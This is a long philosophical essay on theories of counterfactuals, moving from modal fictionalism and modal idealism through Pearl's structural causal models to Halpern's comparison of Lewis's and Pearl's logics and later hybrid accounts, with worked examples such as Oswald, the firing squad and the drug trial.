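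This account of counterfactuals is circular if "according to" is explained in the natural way, on which P is true according to a story if P would be true if the story were. It then explains a counterfactual about a match by means of a counterfactual about a story. Bob Hale added a dilemma in 1995. If the story of possible worlds couldn't have been true, then on Lewis's rule every counterfactual that begins "If the story were true" is trivially true, so every claim is true according to the story, including that the match lights and that it doesn't. If the story is false but could have been true, Rosen has to translate "the story could have been true" as "if the story were true, there would be a world where it is true", which is a truism and doesn't mean the same thing.

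Rosen responded by taking "according to the story" as basic. He admitted that this was unsatisfying, since the phrase seems open to further analysis. He added that Lewis was no better off, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Modal Fictionalism* explains. Lewis thought that what is true in a story is what is true in certain worlds, but that account doesn't work for a story about all the worlds at once. This is a fair reply to Lewis, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept the phrase as basic.

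Rosen and Stuart Brock each noticed in 1993 that the recipe might refute itself:

1. According to the story, it is true at every world that there are many worlds.
2. So, by the recipe, there must be many worlds.
3. So there are many worlds.

Harold Noonan replied in 1994 that the first step is a mistake. In Lewis's 1968 system, something exists at a world only if it is *in* that world, and no world contains another. Rosen accepted this correction, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Fictionalism* (2002) reports that others dispute it.

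A more modest version, which Rosen called "timid", avoids most of these problems. Timid fictionalists think that things such as blue swans are possible independently of the story about worlds, which we tell to help us reason correctly. John Divers argued in 1999 that this is safe, because if one claim about worlds follows from another, the corresponding claims about what is possible follow too. Timid fictionalists can also use a counterfactual to explain "according to the story", since they aren't using the story to explain counterfactuals. But then they haven't explained what makes it true that the match would have lit.

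### Worlds made by the mind

In *Causality, Counterfactuals, and Belief*, Franz Huber (2023) defends a view he calls modal idealism. On this view, a possible world is a complete description of reality in some language, meaning any system of thought or representation. The accurate description is the actual world, and the inaccurate ones are the other possible worlds. All of them are ideas, and nothing outside our ideas corresponds to words like "could" and "would".

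Huber also changes Lewis's rule by ranking worlds by how normal they are instead of how similar they are to ours. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" requires that the match lights in all the most normal worlds where I strike it. If our world is less normal than those, the match must also light in every world where I strike it that is at least as normal as ours. The sentence is still true or false. Reality determines which description is accurate, and that description and our language together determine what counts as normal.

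Lewis thought that other worlds couldn't be creatures of his imagination, because then, in a passage quoted in the essay *So many worlds, so much to do*, "I could imagine them to be any way I liked." Huber can answer that we don't choose our ideas so freely. People find themselves thinking in terms of what could have happened, just as they find themselves thinking in terms of "not" and "and", and nobody can make a contradiction true by imagining it.

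A more troubling objection is that if other worlds are ideas, nothing could have happened differently before there was anyone to have ideas. An asteroid struck the Earth about 66 million years ago, and it could have missed, but the view seems to imply that missing was impossible then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry about fictionalism, that blue swans would be possible even if nobody had ever told a story. It also reports Sauchelli's point that Caesar could wonder whether to cross the Rubicon without access to any theory of possible worlds.

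A modal idealist has a good reply to the simplest version of this objection. A dinosaur could weigh five tonnes before anybody invented the tonne, because we use our unit to describe its weight. In the same way, we use our ideas to describe the asteroid, and our descriptions of that time include ones where it misses. We can even say, "If nobody had ever existed, the asteroid could still have missed." We evaluate this by describing a universe without people and asking, in our own language, what could have happened there. The answer doesn't depend on anyone in that universe thinking about it. Rosen could answer the worry about blue swans in much the same way.

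But this only shows that the modal idealist can *say* the right things, whereas the objection is about explanation. Most of us think we say the asteroid could have missed because it could have, and modal idealism seems to get this backwards. Pruss finds the same problem in Leibniz's view that possible worlds are ideas in the mind of God. God recognises that a world is possible, so its possibility must come first. If an eternal mind can't make things possible by thinking of them, it's hard to see how ours could. Huber would accept that nothing in reality corresponds to "could", and says that beings who thought in other terms would not be wrong. I find that hard to believe about the match, which could still burn beings who had no word for "would".

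Quine's view that the speaker's imagination settles whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb in Korea gives modal idealism some support. So does a puzzle Huber traces to Quine, about whether Bizet and Verdi would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots. Lewis counted both answers as false, while Stalnaker held by 1981 that they were neither true nor false. Either way, nothing about the two composers favours one answer, and a speaker who prefers one has added something. With the match, imagination may decide which facts to keep, but it doesn't decide whether a dry match lights. Someone who imagines the match soaked is considering a different case, and someone who imagines it dry and still expects it not to light is mistaken.

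### What the substitutes cost

| View | What we must believe in besides our universe's concrete contents | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Modal realism | Countless other universes | Why there are the universes there are, and how we know about them |
| Sets of sentences | Sets and sentence types | Which sentences could be true together |
| Propositions | Propositions and sets of them | Possibility, and how propositions represent |
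| Properties | Properties that nothing has | Possibility, and how we pick out these properties |
| A story | Stories, which may be abstract | "According to the story", or possibility itself on the timid version |
| Ideas | Nothing, if ideas are states of minds | Why our ideas of what would happen are so reliable |

deRosset (2011), in *David Lewis, On the Plurality of Worlds*, describes Lewis's side of the bargain as fewer basic notions in exchange for more things. Lewis thought that reducing the number of basic notions made a theory better even when it solved no particular puzzle. Someone who doesn't share that view has little reason to pay for it with universes.

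What we lose by not believing in the worlds also depends on what we use them for. A theory of counterfactuals can take possibility for granted, but a complete theory of possibility can't, and there Lewis has a real advantage over most of his rivals. For counterfactuals, I would use sets of sentences as the worlds, despite their trouble with unnamed properties, because we understand how sentences represent things and can compare the sets without using another counterfactual. However, each set describes a whole universe, and nobody has ever written one down.

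## How does Pearl evaluate a counterfactual with a causal model?

Judea Pearl asked how people agree so quickly about the Kennedy sentences when they know so little about the case. He answered that they store a model of what causes what. To evaluate a counterfactual, they change one part of the model and work out what follows.

Pearl told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect*, that he wants to capture how people think, so that a robot could talk with us naturally, and that how nature is built is a separate question. Given this aim, his main complaint about Lewis is that if people judged counterfactuals by the closeness of possible worlds, their minds would have to represent which worlds are closer to which. If a world consisted of only ten yes-or-no facts, there would be 1,024 possible worlds, and ranking all the others by their closeness to each one would take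 more than a million entries. With twenty facts, it would take about a trillion. Pearl thinks we should scrap any theory of the mind that needs so much storage.

This criticism is a little unfair to Lewis. His four priorities are a short rule, so nobody would have to store the ranking they produce, and he wasn't describing how people think. But applying the rule still means comparing the histories of whole universes, and Pearl is right that people must be doing something that takes less computation.

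Pearl also thinks people's agreement about counterfactuals is evidence of how they evaluate them. If each of us had a private idea of which worlds were close, we would constantly disagree about what would have happened. He infers that people share a measure of closeness, and that it must be compact and highly structured to fit in a mind.

### Variables and equations

Pearl calls his theory "structural", after the structural equation models that economists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. "Mental simulation" refers to its psychological side, the idea that people run something like these models in their heads. The mathematics does not depend on whether people do this.

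A structural causal model consists of:

- a set V of variables whose values the model explains;
- a set U of background variables, whose own causes the model leaves out (Pearl calls them exogenous);
- an equation for each variable in V, which gives its value in terms of its causes, vᵢ = fᵢ(v, u);
- if we don't know the background values, a probability P(u) for each combination of them.

Once the background variables have values, the equations fix everything else. Chance comes in only because we are ignorant of the background.

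Take a model of an exam in which a student's mark depends on hours of study:

Score = 50 + 5 × Hours + Background

The background variable covers everything else that affects the mark, such as talent, sleep and luck. Hours has its own equation, which here sets it to the number the student's circumstances and habits produce.

Pearl reads the equals sign as a programmer reads an assignment, working out the right-hand side and giving the result to the variable on the left. Algebra would let us rearrange the equation to give Hours in terms of Score, but the result would not describe what causes what. If a clerk adds ten points to a mark by mistake, the student hasn't studied for two more hours. To show the direction of causation, Pearl draws his models as diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect, a notation the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in the 1920s. He told Carroll that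 a robot without arrows in its model would try to prevent tomorrow's rain by moving the needle of a barometer.

Pearl says that an effect "listens to" its causes. For example, a barometer's reading responds to the air pressure, but changing the reading doesn't change the pressure. Someone has to decide what causes what before any calculation can start, and Pearl admits that this takes human judgment as well as data.

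### Replacing an equation

Suppose an automatic controller turns on a garden sprinkler according to the season. If you see the sprinkler running, you can infer that it's probably summer, but if you turned it on yourself, you can't infer anything about the season. To represent your action in the model, Pearl replaces the controller's equation for the sprinkler with "Sprinkler = on" and leaves the other equations alone. He calls this an intervention and writes it do(Sprinkler = on).

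He uses the same operation to define a counterfactual. Let M be the model, and let Mₓ be the model we get by replacing the equation for X with X = x. Then:

Yₓ(u) = the value of Y in Mₓ when the background variables have the values u

Pearl treats the antecedent of "Y would be y had X been x" as an instruction to make the smallest change to the model that guarantees X = x. The counterfactual is true in situation u if solving the model's altered equations gives Y = y.

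The student's old equation must be removed, because if it sets Hours to 4 and we simply add "Hours = 6", the model contradicts itself. Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to Pearl's definition in 1966, but they had no operation for removing an equation, so they couldn't handle a supposition that contradicted what had actually happened.

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie imagine early humans planning a mammoth hunt. To judge whether a ninth hunter would help, the hunters change eight to nine in their mental model and re-estimate the chance of success, without rethinking the wind or the rain. Pearl avoids the storage problem because we can answer a huge number of counterfactual questions by altering a few equations one at a time.

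### Three steps

We usually know some facts about what happened, and these facts are evidence about the background. Pearl therefore evaluates a counterfactual in three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use the facts to infer the values of the background variables.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the antecedent's variable.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the altered model, using the background values from the first step.

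Suppose a student studied for 4 hours and scored 80. The equation gives 80 = 50 + 20 + Background, so this student's Background is 10. To find what the student would have scored with 6 hours, we keep Background at 10, set Hours to 6, and get 50 + 30 + 10 = 90.

If a new student is going to study for 6 hours and we know nothing else about them, our best guess for their score is 50 + 30 + 0 = 80, since background averages 0. The counterfactual answer uses the same model and the same hours, but it is ten points higher because it is about someone who has already shown that they do better than average.

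*The Book of Why* has a longer example, in which the antecedent changes more than one thing. Alice has no college degree and six years of experience. The model of her firm is:

- Salary = $65,000 + $2,500 × Experience + $5,000 × Education + Background₁
- Experience = 10 − 4 × Education + Background₂

Education is 0 for a high school diploma and 1 for a college degree. Experience falls with education because people spend about four years getting a degree. Alice earns $81,000, and her background values are $1,000 for salary and −4 for experience. If Education is set to 1, her experience becomes 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 years and her salary becomes $65,000 + $5,000 + $5,000 + $1,000 = $76,000, so a college degree would have lowered her salary by $5,000 a year. A statistician who fitted the salary equation to the firm's data and changed only Alice's education would have kept her six years of experience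 and estimated $85,000. Pearl and Mackenzie point out that no one can tell from the data which estimate is right, because the answer depends on whether education affects experience or the other way round.

This also gives an answer to Nelson Goodman's question about which facts to keep when we suppose that a match had been struck. We keep the background and recompute whatever the antecedent affects. The match stays dry, because striking it doesn't change whether it was dry. We drop the fact that it never lit, because lighting is an effect of striking. Goodman couldn't draw this line without using another counterfactual. Pearl draws it with the arrows, and in *Sufficient Causes* (2019) he stresses that the model he starts from contains no counterfactuals, only a description of how fires start and some probabilities. He treats "listens to" as basic, but whether his approach breaks Goodman's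 circle depends on whether we can understand "fire listens to oxygen" without already knowing that there would have been no fire without oxygen.

When the facts leave the background uncertain, the first step produces probabilities instead of a single value. In *Sufficient Causes* there is a fire exactly when someone strikes a match and there is oxygen. Let one fair coin decide whether there is oxygen and another whether someone strikes a match. If we intervene and strike a match, there will be a fire half the time. But suppose we learn that there is no fire. That rules out the combination of oxygen and a struck match. The other three combinations are equally likely and only one has oxygen, so the chance that striking a match would have started a fire is one in three.

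Pearl's calculation contains an error here. The quantity he defines is also conditional on nobody having struck a match, which brings the answer back to one half. His other version does not have this problem. In it, a single coin decides both oxygen and striking, so they always occur together or not at all. An intervention to strike a match still starts a fire half the time. But if there was no fire, there was no oxygen, so a match would certainly have failed to start one.

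### Oswald, Nixon and the hat

The Kennedy sentences need only a small model. Let two background variables settle whether Oswald decides to fire and whether a backup gunman is in place. The equations are:

- Oswald fires if he decides to.
- The backup fires if he is in place and Oswald doesn't fire.
- Kennedy dies if either of them fires.

Suppose we think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a backup was in place.

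For "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", we treat Oswald's innocence as new information. We give up our evidence that he fired, but we still know that Kennedy died. The equations then imply that the backup was in place and fired. The probability that there was a backup rises from 1 in 100 to 1, so the sentence is true.

To evaluate "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", we start with the facts that Oswald fired and Kennedy died. These facts don't change the chance that there was a backup gunman, which stays at 1 in 100, because a backup wouldn't have fired if Oswald did. Then we replace Oswald's equation with "Oswald doesn't fire" and solve the model again. Kennedy now dies only if there was a backup, so the chance that someone else would have killed him is 1 in 100, and most people would call the sentence false. A conspiracy theorist who is sure there was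 a backup will follow the same procedure and call it true.

So a listener uses the same model for both sentences. They add a fact to it for the first sentence, which changes what they believe about the backup, and replace an equation for the second, which leaves that belief unchanged. This partly meets Rott's demand for a theory that explains what the two sentences share.

Pearl also has an answer to Kit Fine's case against Lewis, in which Nixon presses the button but the signal fails. He replies that the smallest change that makes Nixon press the button doesn't include the signal failing. In a model where the missiles launch if Nixon presses the button and the wire is intact, we replace the equation for the button so that he presses it. We leave the wire as it actually is, which is intact, and the result is war. This method doesn't require weighing the size of a miracle against the amount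 of matching history, as Lewis's priorities do.

The answer depends on what we put in the model, though. If an aide had orders to cut the wire whenever Nixon reached for the button, the model would need an equation for the wire, and the same procedure would predict peace.

The three steps also handle the two cases that Lewis admitted he couldn't explain, Jones's hat and the declined bet. Because the rain was enough to make Jones wear his hat, we can't infer what he would have randomly chosen on a dry day. When we replace the rain with dry weather, there is only an even chance that he wears the hat, so we can't say that he would have worn it. The coin toss doesn't depend on your bet, so the coin still lands heads when we change the bet, and you would have won.

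### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. He borrowed the approach from Alan Turing, who proposed judging a thinking machine by the questions it could answer.

The lowest rung is seeing. A shop manager might ask how likely customers who buy toothpaste are to buy dental floss too, and sales records are enough to answer that. The middle rung is doing. Here the manager asks what would happen to floss sales if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. Old records can mislead, because the price may have been high when toothpaste was scarce everywhere and customers had nowhere cheaper to go. The manager needs an experiment, or a causal model that includes the state of the market.

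Pearl calls the top rung of his ladder of causation imagining, and counterfactuals belong there. For example, I took an aspirin and my headache went away, and I want to know whether it would have gone away without the aspirin. No experiment can both give me the aspirin and withhold it on the same occasion.

The top two rungs differ, although "What if I do this?" and "What if I had done that?" sound like the same question asked at different times. Pearl shows the difference with a guessing game. You win a dollar if you correctly guess the toss of a fair coin, and otherwise you lose one. Experiments will show that guessing heads wins half the time and so does guessing tails. But if you have just won, you can be sure that you would have lost with the other guess.

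In a rigged version of the game, the organiser ignores your guess and pays out whenever the coin lands heads. If you never see the coin, you cannot tell this game from the fair one, however many times you play, because each guess still wins half the time. But if you have just won the rigged game, you would also have won with the other guess, whereas in the fair game you would have lost. The counterfactual therefore differs even though every intervention on your guess gives the same chance of winning in both games. A theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* shows that data from one rung almost always leave questions on the higher rungs unsettled.

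Pearl thought that the philosophy behind Tim Maudlin's 2019 review of *The Book of Why* conflated the top two rungs, intervention and counterfactuals. In *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he agrees that people can describe an action with a counterfactual, but they don't have to. We can answer questions about averages by erasing arrows in a diagram and using probabilities, and a randomised trial can check the result. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl says that to answer questions about a particular case, such as whether a drug killed Joe, we must know the equations and how likely each background value is. Without that knowledge, we may be able to give only a range of probabilities.

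### Whether the worlds exist

According to Pearl and Mackenzie, we can explain what people mean when they say that one thing caused another without settling whether other worlds exist "as physical or even metaphysical entities". It's enough that people can imagine alternative worlds, judge which is closer to ours, and do this consistently enough to agree. *The Book of Why* suggests that many of the critics who attacked Lewis's claim that other worlds are real, and perhaps Lewis too, missed this point, which it treats as the most important one. The book credits people's agreement to the "amazing uniformity of the architecture of the human mind". We live in the same world and share a mental model of its causes, and a world is close if we have to take apart very little of that model to reach it.

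*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu 2022), a survey of fairness in machine learning, reports this passage with two changes. It leaves out the "perhaps" about Lewis, and it says that it took Pearl's work to defend Lewis's claims. Pearl's book defends only Lewis's claim that people compare our world with alternatives, and sets aside his view that the alternatives exist.

In his 2013 paper, Pearl repeated a remark from 2000 that his counterfactuals rest on the mechanisms that govern worlds and are "not based on an abstract notion of similarity among hypothetical worlds". Small surgeries on a model replace Lewis's "elusive" miracles. If we need to rank worlds by similarity, we can derive the ranking from the surgeries afterward.

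The two remarks are compatible on closeness, since the 2018 book also defines it by changes to a model, but they differ over what the model is. In 2000 Pearl based counterfactuals on mechanisms in the world, while the 2018 book emphasizes a model that people share. A shared model can explain why people agree about counterfactuals, but something else has to make them true, because everyone's model could be wrong. For example, suppose eighteenth-century doctors agreed that a patient would have died without bloodletting. On the 2018 account, their shared model explains how they understood one another, but whether they were right depends on the mechanisms of the body.

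Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that people's mental models agree as much as Pearl supposes. They give the example of Nora, a Latina applicant whom a lender turns down. People disagree about what race is, and so about what else would have been different if she hadn't been Latina and whether she would have got the loan. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that a speculative theory of the mind can't settle which imagined Nora we should compare with the real one, and that no causal model captures the world from a neutral standpoint. They also describe causal modelling as building on Lewis's ordering of worlds, the reverse of Pearl's remark from 2000. Their objection doesn't depend on that claim, because people can disagree about the arrows in a causal model as easily as about which worlds are closest.

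The objection is a good one for cases like Nora's, and Quine's question about Caesar in Korea shows that people also disagree about counterfactuals that don't involve race. Pearl's evidence of consensus comes mostly from easy examples, such as Oswald and the aspirin. His method does help when people disagree, because they can write down their equations and find the one they disagree about. With race, though, some of them will object that it doesn't belong in an equation at all.

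## Do Lewis's and Pearl's accounts give the same answers?

Lewis's and Pearl's accounts give the same answers in easy cases. On both, Goodman's dry match would have lit if I had struck it, and there would have been a war if Nixon had pressed the button. In 1998 David Galles and Pearl claimed that the agreement is much more general. They compared the patterns of inference that hold on each account whatever the subject, and concluded that causal models without loops place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those that Lewis's theory imposes. A model has a loop if a variable affects itself through other variables, as when Ben's mood depends on Cat's and Cat's depends on Ben's.

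Halpern (2011) checked the claim in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* and found that the argument for it fails, although a narrower version of the claim is true.

### Three guests who stayed at home

Halpern's counterexample has three yes-or-no variables and no story, but a party will do. Ann, Ben and Cat all stayed at home, and suppose that:

- If Ann had gone, she would have gone alone.
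- If Ann and Ben had gone, Cat would have gone too.
- If Ann and Cat had gone, Ben would have gone too.

On Lewis's rule, all of these can be true together. The closest world to ours might be one where Ann goes alone, and the next closest one where all three go. But they can't all be true in a causal model without loops. Once Ann is going, Ben's and Cat's decisions each make a difference to the other, so Ben's equation must depend on Cat and Cat's on Ben, which creates a loop.

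The party example violates an axiom that Galles and Pearl call "reversibility". Under this axiom, if setting X and W would give Y the value y, and setting X and Y to those values would give W the value w, then setting X alone would give Y the value y. Every loop-free causal model obeys the axiom and some of Lewis's structures don't, so causal models do add a restriction. Galles and Pearl proved both facts themselves, and Halpern remarks that their argument supports the opposite of what they claimed.

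Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant to exclude loops on Lewis's side too. Nobody had defined what that would mean, so Halpern did. In his definition, the variables have an order, and in the closest worlds changing a later variable never changes an earlier one. With that restriction, exactly the same sentences are valid on both accounts, as long as every antecedent only sets one or more variables to particular values.

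Halpern proves this by translating each kind of model into the other. The worlds are all the possible combinations of the variables' values, and the equations determine which world is closest. Suppose lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match there, and the forest burns. In the closest world without the match, lightning still strikes. The forest burns in that world if either cause is enough to start a fire, but not if the wood is so wet that a fire needs both. To translate the other way, we find each variable's equation from the values it has in the closest worlds where the earlier variables have given values. A loop-free model has only one solution, so there is always a single closest world, as Stalnaker wanted and Lewis did not.

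Some models with loops violate Lewis's logic instead. Suppose now that Ann goes exactly if Cat goes and Ben doesn't, Ben goes exactly if Ann goes and Cat doesn't, and Cat goes exactly if Ben goes and Ann doesn't. Then nobody goes. If we intervene to send Ann, Ben follows and Cat stays at home. If we send Ben, Cat follows and Ann stays at home, and if we send Cat, Ann follows and Ben stays at home.

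No ranking of worlds by closeness can give all these answers. Suppose Ann goes in one of the closest worlds where at least one of the three goes. That world must also be one of the closest worlds where Ann goes, so Ben goes and Cat doesn't. But then it is also one of the closest worlds where Ben goes, so Cat does go, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction follows if we start with Ben or Cat.

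This argument supposes that Ann *or* Ben *or* Cat goes. Galles and Pearl had set aside one of Lewis's axioms as irrelevant because its antecedent contains "or", which interventions don't allow. Halpern showed that a proof may need such an axiom even if no antecedent in its premises or conclusion contains "or". He knows of no interesting real situation that behaves like the fussy guests, and doubts that such models are good models of causation. Galles and Pearl's mistake therefore matters more for the logic than for people using Pearl's method, who mostly apply it to models without loops.

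### Imaging

In 1976 Lewis described imaging, a way of updating probabilities when we suppose something instead of learning it. When we learn that something is true, we rule out the worlds where it is false and scale up the probabilities of the others in proportion. Imaging instead moves each excluded world's probability only to the remaining worlds closest to it.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, half with mild cases and half with severe ones. Patients with mild cases take a drug with probability 0.8, and those with severe cases take it with probability 0.2. Among those who take it, 90% of patients with mild cases and 50% of patients with severe cases recover.

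| | Took the drug | Took it and recovered | Didn't take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 360 | 100 |
| Severe | 100 | 50 | 400 |

If we learn that a patient took the drug, the chance that they recovered is 410 out of 500, or 0.82. The chance is high partly because most people who took the drug were only mildly ill.

If we suppose instead that everyone took the drug, imaging moves each of the 500 patients who didn't take it to worlds where they do and are just as ill as they actually are. Of these patients, 90 of the 100 mild cases and 200 of the 400 severe cases recover. Adding the 410 who actually took the drug and recovered gives 700 out of 1,000, or 0.70. Pearl's intervention gives the same answer because it weights the recovery rates for mild and severe cases by their shares of all the patients: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

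Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, shows that the two always agree in loop-free models if imaging meets two conditions:

- **Equal histories.** The closest worlds to an excluded world are those that match it in everything the action doesn't affect, and they all count as equally close.
- **Proportional shares.** The excluded world divides its probability among them in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

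To see why, let x be the action, y the outcome and z everything the action doesn't affect. The world (x, y, z) starts with probability P(x, y, z). The excluded worlds with the same z have a total probability of P(z) × (1 − P(x|z)), and our world receives the fraction P(y|x, z) of it. Since P(x, y, z) is P(y|x, z) × P(z) × P(x|z), the sum simplifies to

P(y|x, z) × P(z),

which is the probability of that world after do(x). Adding up over every z gives the average we calculated for the patients.

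The condition about histories makes imaging agree with Pearl. Without it, we could count all the worlds where a patient takes the drug as equally close, and imaging would give 0.82, the same as learning. But to apply the condition we have to know what the drug doesn't affect, and Pearl gets that from the arrows in a causal model. He defends the condition by arguing that a world with a different past would need changes to more mechanisms than one where only the action differs, which is close to Lewis's view of miracles.

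Even then, 0.70 isn't always the probability that Lewis's counterfactual is true. For a patient who didn't take the drug, "If this patient had taken the drug, they would have recovered" is true under Lewis's rule only if they recover in *all* the closest worlds where they take it. Under Pearl's conditions, they don't recover in some of those worlds. The sentence is therefore true only of the 410 patients who took the drug and recovered, which gives it a probability of 0.41. Rosella and Sprenger (2023) note in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* that the two quantities are sure to match only if there is always a single closest world. Pearl ensures there is one by treating chance as ignorance about background variables, which determine what would happen to each patient.

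### "Or" in the antecedent

Suppose a captain signals, two soldiers fire, and the prisoner dies, though either shot alone would have killed him. Would he have lived if one or the other of the soldiers hadn't fired? We could stop either soldier or both, and the prisoner lives only if we stop both. Pearl's definition doesn't specify which of these interventions to make, so it gives no answer. Lewis's rule does give one, because it applies to any antecedent. Stopping one soldier is presumably a smaller departure from our world than stopping two, so the prisoner would still have died.

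In 2012, the philosopher R. A. Briggs extended Pearl's method by requiring the consequent to be true under every intervention that makes the antecedent true. This rule also implies that the prisoner would not have been sure to live. But under it, "if A or B had been the case, C would have been" always implies "if B had been the case, C would have been". Suppose that if I had ordered tea or coffee, I would have ordered tea. Then it would follow that if I had ordered coffee, I would have ordered tea.

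Rosella and Sprenger use the same set of interventions to calculate a probability. In their version, the soldiers sometimes fail to fire and the prisoner sometimes survives being shot. Given that the prisoner died, their method puts the chance that he would have lived at 0.598 if we stop only one soldier, whichever one it is, and 0.9 if we stop both. They give more weight to interventions that leave more of the model's causal dependencies intact. Stopping one soldier removes one dependency and stopping both removes three, so the weights are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and the weighted average is about 0.64. This is a reasonable compromise, but other weights would be reasonable too.

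Pearl is wary of such extensions because of a case about taxis. You have had a terrible meal at restaurant 1, and you say that you should have asked the driver to take you to either of the other two restaurants in town. When drivers choose, they take 80% of customers to restaurant 1 and 10% to each of the others. If we rule out restaurant 1 and keep the ratio between the other two, you would have had a 0.5 chance of ending up at restaurant 2.

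But suppose there are two types of driver. One in ten is paid by restaurant 3 and takes everybody there. The rest take 8/9 of their customers to restaurant 1 and 1/9 to restaurant 2. The overall figures are still 80%, 10% and 10%. If we now rule out restaurant 1 for each type separately, nine drivers in ten have only restaurant 2 left, so your chance of ending up there is 90%.

For example, if the food is good 90% of the time at restaurant 2 and 30% of the time at restaurant 3, your chance of a good meal is 0.60 on the pooled calculation and 0.84 on the other. Without more information, Pearl's structural analyst will say only that the chance is between 0.30 and 0.90. An instruction to go to restaurant 2 avoids this problem, because the chance of a good meal there doesn't depend on how the drivers choose.

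Pearl also gives the defender of imaging a reply, which is that the answer should depend on what we know. Someone who believes the story about two types of driver should say 0.9, and someone with no reason to believe it should say 0.5. That is a fair account of what to believe, but it doesn't tell us what would have happened. To find that out, we could add your instruction to the model as a variable, along with an equation for how each driver responds to it. "Anywhere but restaurant 1" then becomes an ordinary intervention. The firing squad case is harder to handle this way, because nobody there chooses which soldier holds fire.

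### Antecedents that break the equations

Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, asks what would have happened to the prisoner if someone had replaced the bullets with rubber ones. In the model, he dies if either soldier fires, and there is no variable for the bullets. No intervention can make the antecedent true, so we can't use the model to conclude that he would have lived. We can add a variable for the bullets, but only after somebody has thought of them.

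It is less clear how Pearl's account should treat "If one of the soldiers had been subversive and done the opposite of what the captain ordered". This supposition gives the soldier a different equation, but Pearl's surgery replaces an equation only with a constant. Lewis has no special difficulty here, since a disobedient soldier breaks no law of nature. The "laws" of a causal model include facts about how particular people behave, and we can suppose that those facts were different as easily as we can suppose that a match is wet.

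Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals cause similar trouble. Suppose that a test for a disease sometimes gives false positives, and that you are healthy and test negative. Vandenburgh considers what would be the case if the counterfactual "if you tested positive, you would have the disease" were true. We naturally imagine that the test is more accurate and you are still healthy. But Vandenburgh's extension of Pearl's method keeps the test as it is, so it can make that counterfactual true only by giving you the disease.

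### Reasoning back to causes

Suppose now that the captain gave no signal and nobody fired. If the first soldier had fired, would the captain have signalled? Pearl's method replaces the soldier's equation and leaves the captain's unchanged, so the answer is no. The answer is also no on Lewis's standard reading, but he allowed that in special contexts we may favour the backtracking reading, on which the answer is yes.

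Vandenburgh gets the backtracking answer from a causal model by changing background variables and leaving the equations intact. If the soldier fires only on a signal, and the captain signals only if a court orders the execution, the only way to make the soldier fire is to change the court's decision. So if the soldier had fired, the captain would have signalled. This no longer follows if we add a background variable for whether the soldier fires on his own initiative.

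Pearl has a good practical reason to exclude backtracking. Central banks tend to cut interest rates in particular economic conditions. A banker who reasoned "if I cut rates, the economy would be in the condition it's usually in when banks cut rates" would mistake a correlation for an effect of the cut. To decide what to do, the banker should hold present conditions fixed.

But holding the past fixed can also give the wrong answer, and Bennett's case of Al Gore is as much a problem for Pearl's account as for Lewis's. In a model with a variable for who is president in each month, Pearl's surgery would make Gore president in November 2001 but leave George W. Bush's inauguration in January 2001 unchanged.

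Allowing backtracking also changes the logic. Vandenburgh describes two lamps and three switches, all off. Switch 1 lights the first lamp, switch 3 lights the second, and switch 2 lights both. If the second lamp were on, switch 1 would still be off, since switch 2 or switch 3 would be enough. The first lamp might also be on, because of switch 2. Lewis's logic then implies that if *both* lamps were on, switch 1 would be off. This is false under Vandenburgh's method, because switches 1 and 3 together would light both lamps, as would switch 2 alone, and neither set of switches contains the other. Anyone who thinks that flipping one switch is a smaller change than flipping two will agree with Lewis.

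### Combining the two accounts

Several authors have tried to keep Lewis's closest worlds but rank worlds using a causal model. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, ranks them by how normal they are. One constraint makes worlds that break the model's equations less normal, much as Lewis's priorities make worlds with miracles less close. Another favours worlds that match the actual facts. A single ranking that meets both constraints preserves everything the causal model implies about counterfactuals.

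Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, build each world from a list of facts and a list of causal rules. One world is at least as close to ours as another if it keeps every rule and fact of our world that the other keeps. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the list of rules.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues give the example of a video game where pressing a key makes a character jump, and nobody has pressed it. On their theory, if someone had pressed the key, the character *might* have jumped. In one of the closest worlds, the rule holds and the character jumps. In another, the rule fails and the character stands still, as it actually does. Neither world is closer, since the first keeps more rules and the second keeps more facts. Fine used this trade-off against Lewis in the Nixon case,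 and both Pearl's surgery and Lewis's 1979 priorities were designed to avoid it. To conclude that the character *would* have jumped, Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues have to add to the antecedent that the rule still holds.

The same feature helps them identify causes. In one of Lewis's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and shatters it. Her throw was the cause, even though Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown. On their theory, the bottle *might* have survived without Suzy's throw, because in one of the closest worlds Billy's rock still never hits it. If Billy hadn't thrown, nothing else would have had to change, so the bottle *would* still have shattered. They prove that, in loop-free models, a test of this kind always agrees with Halpern's definition of a cause, which uses interventions.

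Halpern and Pass (2025) go further in *Causality Without Causal Models* and define causes in any framework that has counterfactuals, including Lewis's. Roughly, A caused B if both happened and there is some true fact C such that, if A hadn't happened and C had still been true, B wouldn't have happened. A must also contain nothing unnecessary. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because C can be the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. Billy's throw doesn't count, because C would have to be that Suzy's rock missed, which is false.

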